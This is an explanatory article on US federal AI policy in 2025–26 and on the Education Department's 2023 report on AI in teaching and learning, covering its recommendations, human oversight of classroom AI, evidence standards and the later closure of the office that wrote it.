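### White House policy from 2025 to 2026

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Three days later, he signed Executive Order 14179, in which he called for an AI Action Plan. He also told officials to review what agencies had done under the old order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy.

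When the government again asked for comments, it received 10,068 responses that addressed the request, according to NITRD. That was about 20 times as many as OSTP had reportedly received in 2023. Far more people had used AI by the time of the later request, so the difference may reflect wider interest in AI more than anything about the requests themselves.

In 2023, OSTP asked how to capture AI's benefits across the economy, raise workers' productivity and bring AI into public services. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) described the change from Biden's AI policy to Trump's as one from a "risk-averse approach" to "full-throttle acceleration". That description is roughly right about regulation, but it makes Biden's policy look more cautious than it was.

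The White House published the plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. It proposes more than 90 actions on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security, and is the closest thing to the national strategy that Biden's officials had promised. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed the attention to infrastructure, federal use of AI and safety testing, but argued that the country also needed strict export controls and standards that require developers to be open about their work.

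Trump went further against regulation in December 2025, when he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked his advisers to propose a single national framework for Congress to pass. On 29 September 2026 he signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet: President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026), though a new name does not in itself change what developers have to do.

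In 2023 the stated aim was to "harness the benefits and mitigate the risks of AI". Since 2025 it has been to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" without unnecessary burdens on private companies. Both the Biden and Trump administrations wanted the United States to lead, with more AI in government and a workforce able to use it. In the request for information, OSTP listed the ban on selling advanced AI chips to China among Biden's achievements, and America's AI Action Plan, published under Trump, called for better enforcement of such controls.

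Biden's officials were more worried about the release of harmful systems, and accepted that some developers of safe models would have to spend time on reports and tests. Trump's officials accepted a greater risk that the government would learn of a danger late, because they were more worried about falling behind China.

Some of the RFI's concerns about harm survived the change. OSTP had asked how the law should deal with AI-generated sexual content made without consent, and in May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which made it a crime to publish such images of real people. Six of the RFI's 29 questions were about equity and climate, but the Action Plan mentioned these topics mainly as things to remove from federal policy.

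## The Education Department's report on AI in schools

The third document of 23 May 2023 was the U.S. Department of Education's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Teaching and Learning* (2023), a 71-page report for teachers, school leaders and the companies that sell software to schools. It covers learning, teaching, classroom assessment and research. The Department's Office of Educational Technology produced it with support from Digital Promise, an education non-profit. The report is advice without the force of law, and American states and school districts make most decisions about teaching.

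To prepare the report, the Department held four listening sessions in June and August 2022. More than 700 people attended, and the panellists included classroom teachers as well as computer scientists such as Peter Norvig. The main topic was how to keep people at the centre of decisions about students. The participants chose to come, so their views are not a reliable guide to what most teachers thought.

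The sessions also took place months before the release of ChatGPT. Many of the report's examples therefore concern older software that adapts maths exercises, scores essays or monitors students during exams. The Department followed the public discussion of chatbots in early 2023 but decided not to focus on any particular tool, because AI changes quickly. As a result, the report's general questions about data and control still apply to newer products. But it says very little about cheating, which was many teachers' first worry about ChatGPT.

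### Automation based on associations

The Department defined AI as "automation based on associations". An association is a pattern that links one thing with another, such as skipped homework with a failed course. A computer can find such patterns in data or take them from experts.

The Department drew two shifts from this definition. Older school software captures data and provides resources, such as a library of exercises. AI detects patterns in the data and can decide which exercise a student gets next.

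The definition covers both a maths tutor built from experts' rules and a chatbot that writes an essay by adding one likely word at a time. It is less useful for telling AI apart from ordinary software, because a program that emails parents after three absences also automates an association. Its practical advantage is that a principal who hears that a product uses AI can ask which associations it relies on, where they came from and what the product does with them.

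As one example of what can go wrong, the Department said that software that speeds up some students and slows others down could widen gaps in achievement if it relies on incomplete data. The Department did not explain this example in detail, but it mentioned elsewhere that some products consider only a student's last three maths problems, which shows how the harm could happen.

Suppose the software slows a student down after two or more wrong answers out of three. A student who normally gets 80 percent of the problems right will trigger this rule by chance about 10 percent of the time. A classmate who is equally good at maths but still learning English gets only 60 percent right, because the problems contain a lot of text. The rule will slow her down about 35 percent of the time. She then covers less of the course and does worse in the final test, and anyone who looks only at the scores may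 conclude that the software was right to slow her down.

A student who has not understood fractions needs more time on them, so slowing down is not harmful in itself. The danger is that the software slows down the wrong student and nobody checks. A teacher who knows that student could instead give her the same problems with less text. If errors like this systematically affect one group, they are algorithmic discrimination, a term the Department took from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

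### Seven recommendations and six qualities

The Department addressed its recommendations to "education leaders", by which it meant almost anyone with a role in education:

1. Keep humans in the loop.
2. Choose AI models that fit a shared vision for education.
3. Design products around modern principles of learning.
4. Strengthen trust.
5. Inform and involve educators.
6. Focus research on context, trust and safety.
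7. Develop guidelines and guardrails specific to education.

"Context" in the sixth recommendation means the circumstances that a teacher knows about but that are usually missing from software's data. In the Department's example, three students make the same mistake in maths. One has trouble with her eyesight, another has misunderstood the concept and the third has just had a frustrating time in the playground. They need different kinds of help, but a program given only their answers cannot distinguish between the three cases.

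Under the second recommendation, the Department listed six qualities that schools should look for in AI. Five correspond to the protections in the Blueprint, and the Department added the other, which is first in the table. The questions in the table are examples of what a school might ask.

| Quality | Question for a school choosing software |
|---|---|
| Fit with educators' vision for learning | Does it teach what we want students to learn, or only what is easy to score? |
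| Data privacy | Who can see a student's conversations with it? |
| Notice and explanation | Can a teacher tell where it uses AI and why it made a recommendation? |
| Protection against algorithmic discrimination | Does it work as well for students who are learning English? |
| Safety and effectiveness | Is there evidence from schools like ours? |
| Human alternatives | Who can correct a mistake that it makes about a student? |

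Some of these qualities conflict. Software that builds on a student's strengths needs more data about her interests and experiences, and collecting it puts her privacy at greater risk. The Department acknowledged the tension but gave no rule for resolving it.

### The electric bike and the robot vacuum

The Department wanted AI in schools to be more like an electric bike than a robot vacuum cleaner. An electric bike reduces the rider's effort but leaves the rider in control, whereas a robot vacuum works without supervision.

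Teachers should take part in three "loops", which the Department illustrated with a chatbot:

- **During lessons**, teachers explain how to use the chatbot safely, monitor its use and step in when something goes wrong.
- **While planning**, teachers check AI-written lesson plans for flaws and learn from colleagues which prompts work.
- **During design and evaluation**, teachers tell developers what support students need, for example from a homework chatbot, and help to judge the product.

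The Department also wanted AI systems to be inspectable, explainable and overridable. A system is inspectable if a teacher can see, for example, which students keep getting remedial work. It is explainable if she can find out why the system assigned that work, and overridable if she can assign something else when she disagrees. The Department thought she should be protected from any penalty for overriding the system.

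However, an explanation does not make a decision right. The pacing rule above is unfair even though "She got two of her last three problems wrong" fully explains it. A chatbot, by contrast, may give good advice but offer reasons that do not reflect how it produced that advice.

The bike comparison works well for planning, since a teacher can read a lesson plan before using it, but less well during a lesson. If 30 students each receive 20 replies from a chatbot, checking all 600 at five seconds each would take the teacher 50 minutes. She would probably need software to pick out the worrying ones, and then AI would choose what the human in the loop sees. The Department also hoped that AI could help with homework when no teacher is available, which is closer to the robot vacuum.

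### Can teachers catch the errors?

The Department recognised that people trust AI too readily. It cited research on a simulated fire, in which people followed a robot's obviously wrong instructions even after being told it was broken. The result may not apply directly to classrooms, which are calmer than a fire, but a tired teacher with a plausible lesson plan has less reason to be suspicious than those people had.

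Checking also takes time, and the Department admitted that keeping teachers in the loop could create more work for them. It cited a 2020 McKinsey report suggesting that technology could cut teachers' preparation time from 11 hours a week to six. A teacher who spent three minutes checking the AI's comments on each of 100 essays would use up the five hours saved. If she checked less carefully, she would save time but miss more errors.

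Google and Eedi, a British maths-teaching company, tested an AI tutor under close human supervision in *AI Tutoring Can Safely and Effectively Support Students* (2025). Their randomised trial involved 165 students at five UK secondary schools. An AI model drafted messages to students, and expert tutors could revise each draft until they were satisfied with it. The tutors approved 76.4 percent of the drafts unchanged or after changing only one or two characters. Students who received this help solved 66.2 percent of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7 percent for students who had human tutors alone.

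This is encouraging, but the trial was small and one of the AI's developers helped to run it. The supervisors were also expert tutors whose job was to check messages, unlike a teacher with a full class. The approval rate could mean that the drafts were good or that the tutors accepted some too easily. To find out, researchers would have to plant known errors and count how many the tutors caught.

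### What counts as evidence

The Department insisted that AI products meet the standards of evidence in the Elementary and Secondary Education Act, the main federal law on schools, which sets four tiers. "Strong" evidence requires a well-run experiment that assigns the product at random. "Moderate" evidence can come from comparing similar groups without random assignment, and "promising" evidence from a correlation that accounts for other differences between students. The lowest tier requires only a reasoned case, based on earlier research, that the product is likely to work, and some effort to study its effects.

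The Department did not say which tier AI products should reach. This is a serious gap, because the maker of a tutoring chatbot could probably satisfy the lowest tier by citing research on older tutoring software. Reviews of that research found that the software helps students learn, but it typically gave feedback on each step of a maths problem, whereas a chatbot may simply give the student the answer.

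*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. One group practised maths with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, another used a version that gave hints designed with teachers' help, and a control group had no AI. During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised scores by 48 percent and the hint version by 127 percent. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than the control group, while those who had used the hint version did about as well as the control group.

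A company that measured only practice scores would have judged both products successful. The experiment also supports the Department's advice to involve teachers in design, since the hints largely prevented the harm without anyone having to read every conversation. GPT-4 is now old, but a newer model that gives correct answers more often could make copying even more tempting.

Essay-scoring programs can give marks close to a teacher's, but that is not enough evidence either. The Department noted that a student can mislead them with a long essay, or with the right keywords in sentences that make no sense.

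### The office's later work and its closure

In July 2024, the Office of Educational Technology published *Designing for Education with Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for developers. The office asked them to design for teaching and learning, provide evidence, protect civil rights, keep students safe and be open about their products. It also wrote guidance for school district leaders and worked with the Department's civil rights office on how discrimination law applies to AI in schools, according to K-12 Dive.

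Some states used the 2023 report in their own advice. The Arizona Department of Education's *Artificial Intelligence* page, for example, directs schools to it, though this does not show that teachers read or followed the report. By spring 2025, more than half of the states had published guidance on AI, but in a 2024 survey 40 percent of school districts said they had not released their own policy.

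On 12 March 2025 the Trump administration told all seven of the office's employees that it was abolishing their positions. The closure was part of mass layoffs at the Department, according to *The Ed. Dept. Axed Its Office of Ed Tech* (Langreo and Prothero, 2025). The office's publications also went offline. The European Edtech Alliance, a non-profit, put copies on its website, and the think tank New America described its collection in *An Archive of Former Office of Education Technology (OET) Resources* (2025).

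Keith Krueger, who heads an association of school technology leaders, expected the courts to rule that leaving the office without staff was unlawful, because Congress had established it in 1994. He thought the loss of federal leadership would slow schools down. Kristina Ishmael, the office's deputy director when the report came out, said the work would now fall to state and district leaders who might lack the expertise.

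### Federal policy from 2025 to 2026

On 23 April 2025, six weeks after closing the office, Trump signed an executive order on AI education. He wanted students to learn about AI from an early age and teachers to be trained in it, and he set up a White House task force to work on this.

In July the U.S. Department of Education responded with a letter about federal grants. Schools and colleges could spend existing grants on AI for teaching materials, tutoring and career advice, provided they followed the rules of each programme. Under the letter's principles for responsible use, according to K-12 Dive, projects should be led by educators, ethical, accessible to students with disabilities, transparent and in line with privacy law. The letter was more practical than the 2023 report in that it explained how schools could pay for AI.

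In April 2026 the Department finalised a "priority" that lets it favour AI projects when awarding grants. More than 300 people and organisations had commented on the draft, and some wanted no AI in classrooms. The U.S. Department of Education's *Final Priority and Definitions* (2026) added support for training teachers in age-appropriate ways to teach about AI. The Department declined to require parental consent or set new privacy rules for vendors because it thought such matters were "optimally decided at the state and local level".

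Bailey (2026), in *The US Department of Education Just Finalized Its AI in Education Priority*, praised the Department for putting teaching ahead of technology. But he thought it might regret avoiding the question of parental consent, since opposition to AI and screens in schools was growing. He also argued that the priority suited an earlier generation of chatbots better than AI agents, which can act on their own for hours. Agents also make human review harder, because a teacher may have to check a long series of actions instead of one answer.

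### Which ideas survived

The Department still holds that AI must not replace teachers. In August 2026 Education Secretary Linda McMahon said that AI "cannot replace a teacher in the classroom", though it could act as an individual tutor, according to Prokerala's *AI cannot replace teachers, says US Education Secretary* (2026). She also said AI needed guardrails, but that officials "haven't really talked about regulating". The word "guardrails" had implied more federal action in 2023, when the U.S. Department of Education's *Handout* on the report gave stronger regulations and additional requirements as examples.

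The Department also continued to call for evidence. In a letter of August 2026, it argued that schools should judge technology mainly by whether it measurably improves teaching and learning, and not by screen time alone, according to THE Journal's *Department of Education Issues New Guidance on Education Technology and Screen Time* (2026). It wanted companies to provide evaluations of their products and report openly on them.

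Of the report's concerns, algorithmic discrimination is the one from which the Department has since retreated furthest. In July 2026, it stopped objecting to school policies that hurt some groups of students more than others unless the school meant to discriminate, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). Under that standard, a school whose software accidentally held back English learners would probably not be discriminating.

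On 3 December 2026 the Department announced that it was rescinding 118 guidance documents it considered outdated, inconsistent or unnecessary (Modan, 2026, *Education Department rescinds 118 guidance documents*). They included a Biden-era document on AI bias (Klein, 2026, *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools*). This was probably the civil rights guidance of 2024 rather than the 2023 report, which covers much more than bias. Schools can still use the 2023 report's advice, but the office that wrote it no longer exists to update it.
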